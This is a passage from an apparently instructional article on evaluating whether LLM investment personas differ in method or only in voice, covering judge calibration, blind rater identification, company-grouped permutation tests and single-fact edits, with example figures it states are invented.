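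Soumik brought the judges closer to human opinion by having them reason step by step, score each answer against set criteria and judge every pair twice with the order reversed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human opinion rose by 11.5 percentage points. A developer can also test a judge by giving it the folksy and formal Ostrey memos, which contain the same analysis. If the judge consistently prefers one of them, the developer should give it only rewritten memos.

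### Can readers still tell the personas apart?

Blind identification tests whether raters can recognise the personas without their voices. Raters read a rewritten memo, with the verdict removed, and choose whether it came from the value, growth or short-seller persona. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. Raters judge the voice-only, method-only and combined memos in separate sets, and also judge the original versions for comparison.

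The model that wrote a text can often still be identified after the text has been rewritten. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five models had written a text. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 97.8% of the time on the original texts, 91.4% after another model had paraphrased them and 58.1% after that model had summarised them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in content as well as in wording. A paraphrase may also preserve the order of the points and the amount of detail, which are partly style.

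The voice-only personas show how much of the voice remains after rewriting. If raters recognise the method-only personas but do no better than chance on the voice-only ones, the remaining difference comes from the method. If raters recognise both, the developer should look for leftover catchphrases, then check whether the voice has changed what the memos discuss.

A strong language model can do much of the rating. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), models judged separately whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose and which had come up with its ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time about the prose and 97% about the ideas. When people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Gemini 4 Argon recognised the ideas as an AI's only 30% of the time, so the choice of rater matters. Telling a value investor's ideas from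 a growth investor's is a different task, so the developer should check the model's answers against those of a few human readers.

Desai and colleagues found that asking for observations before the verdict improved accuracy, by more than 10 points for one model on AI-written texts with human ideas. The observations also help separate differences in method, such as the short seller's memo comparing profit with cash, from faults in the rewriting, such as numbered points that let a rater recognise the persona.

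A trained classifier is another option, as long as it never sees the test companies during training. Otherwise it might learn that one persona likes Ostrey and recognise the company instead of the method. To avoid this problem when identifying the models behind analyses of 55 political statements, Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, divided the statements into five groups and kept every analysis of a statement in the same group. With 20 companies, the developer can train on 16, test on the other four and repeat until every company has been in the test group.

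The test provides only 100 memos per condition, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 texts per model. A capable language model given examples may therefore work better than a classifier trained from scratch. In Dietrich's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.705 without examples and 0.996 with 40.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer runs the test with fixed evidence and gets these averages for the three combined personas:

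| | Two runs of one persona | Original and reworded persona | Two different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in common | 60% | 57% | 35% |
| Pairs with different verdicts | 12% | 13% | 30% |
| Rank correlation of the companies | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Two runs of the same persona differ in 40% of their questions. Rewording the persona raises this to 43%, so the exact wording of the persona cards matters little. Switching to a different persona raises it to 65%. The ratio of between-persona to within-persona differences is 65/40, or about 1.6, for questions and 30/12, or 2.5, for verdicts.

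The separate cards show that the method accounts for almost all of the effect. Two voice-only personas share 58% of their questions, nearly as many as two repeat runs, while two method-only personas share 37%. But when the developer leaves out the questions printed on the method cards, repeat runs share 55% and different personas share 46%. Most of the original 25-point gap therefore came from questions the developer had written, and a smaller part came from the agents.

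Blind raters identify the voice-only personas 92% of the time before rewriting and 36% afterwards, which is close to guessing. For the method-only personas, the rate falls only from 71% to 66%. The rewriting has removed the voices and left most of the methods intact.

### A permutation test that respects the companies

The averages cover far more pairs of memos than there are memos. Three personas, each run five times on each of 20 companies, produce 300 memos, which form 600 repeat pairs and 1,500 pairs from different personas. One odd memo affects 14 of those pairs, so a standard test that treated every pair as independent would make the result look much more certain than it is.

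A permutation test, which Wang and colleagues also used, avoids this. Here it should shuffle persona labels only among memos on the same company, because a memo on a pump maker and one on a bank would raise different questions under any persona.

Suppose that the value and short-seller personas each analyse Ostrey twice, and that the memos share these proportions of their questions:

| | Value, run 2 | Short seller, run 1 | Short seller, run 2 |
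|---|---|---|---|
| Value, run 1 | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Value, run 2 | – | 30% | 35% |
| Short seller, run 1 | – | – | 60% |

With the true labels, memos by the same persona share 60% of their questions and memos by different personas share 35%, a gap of 25 points. There are only two other ways to pair the four memos, and both give an average of 35% within the pairs and 47.5% between them, a gap of −12.5 points. The true labels give the largest gap of the three pairings, but that would happen by chance one time in three.

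Twenty companies provide much stronger evidence. If each has four memos, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of labels, and chance would rarely make the true ones look best at company after company. A program doesn't need to try them all. It can shuffle the labels within every company 10,000 times and calculate

*p = (1 + shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)*

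If no shuffle matches the real gap, p is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The same procedure works for claims, verdicts and documents. Testing many measures makes a lucky result more likely, so the developer should choose one or two main measures in advance.

A low p-value shows that the personas differ on these 20 companies. To estimate how far the result would extend to other companies, the program can draw 20 companies at random from the set many times, allowing duplicates and keeping each company's memos together, and recalculate the gap each time. If the gap varies greatly between draws, a few companies probably account for most of it.

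### Change one fact and see which persona moves

If the three methods affect how the agents judge a company, each persona should react most to the facts its method depends on. The developer can check this by changing one fact that matters to only one method. Suppose the developer adds to Ostrey's file that the company could start selling pumps to desalination plants, a market ten times the size of its current one.

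| Change to the file | Persona that should react most | Why the others should react less |
|---|---|---|
| Customers owe $67 million at the end of the year, not $95 million | Short seller | The value memo treated the increase as a matter of timing, and the growth method looks at sales over ten years. |
| The company costs $900 million, not $600 million | Value | The growth method accepts a high price, and the short seller already recommends selling. |
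| Ostrey's pumps can't be used for desalination | Growth | The other two methods rely mainly on the existing business. |

Choosing these changes requires reading the method cards carefully. For example, a value method that subtracts the rise in unpaid bills from profit, as the public Buffett pack does, would also react to the first change.

The edited file must also be consistent. If customers owe $28 million less and profit is unchanged, Ostrey should have $28 million more in cash, and the cash flow statement must show the increase. Otherwise a good short seller might notice the discrepancy and become more suspicious.

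The developer runs each persona five times on the original file and five times on the edited one, in new conversations. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to +1, the first change raises the short seller's average score from −0.50 to +0.05. The value persona's score rises by 0.04, the growth persona's by 0.04 and the baseline's by 0.06. Then

*specific reaction = change in the target persona − average change in the others = 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50*

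These invented figures would be strong evidence that the short seller's verdict depends on whether profits arrive as cash. A change that shouldn't matter, such as moving Ostrey's head office to another city, shows how much the scores vary by chance. The voice-only short seller is another check, since its scores should change about as little as the baseline's.

If every persona reacts equally instead, they are all weighing the fact in the same way.

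### How to read the results

No single measure is enough. Wang and colleagues likewise required five things of a trading persona: a difference from the baseline, stable repeat runs, a difference from other personas, varied actions, and behaviour in the direction that the persona describes. For a set of investment personas, these are the main patterns:

| Pattern of results | Reading |
|---|---|
| Raters recognise the personas before rewriting but not afterwards. Questions, claims and verdicts differ no more than in repeat runs. | Wording only |
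| Different personas share fewer questions and claims than repeat runs do, but their verdicts differ no more often. | Different questions with the same verdict |
| One persona scores nearly every company higher or lower, and its ranking matches the baseline's about as well as repeat runs match each other. | Level shift |
| One persona gives the same verdict on almost every company, and changing important facts doesn't alter it. | Action collapse |
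| Personas differ from one another, but repeat runs or reworded versions of one persona differ by about as much. | Chance variation, or sensitivity to the wording of the prompt |
| Questions, claims and rankings differ more than in repeat runs and rewordings, raters recognise the methods after rewriting, and each persona reacts most to the facts that matter to its style. | A distinct view |

A set of personas can show more than one pattern. A short-seller persona might ask questions the others don't and also score every company lower. The value and growth personas might pass when run on one model and fail when run on another.

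A persona's view can be distinct and still be wrong. The short seller could react to unpaid bills as its card requires and lose money on every trade because the customers always pay eventually. A persona can also misrepresent the investor it is named after. A "Buffett" persona that reliably bought companies with falling sales would pass this test, and only a comparison with Buffett's own decisions would reveal the mismatch.
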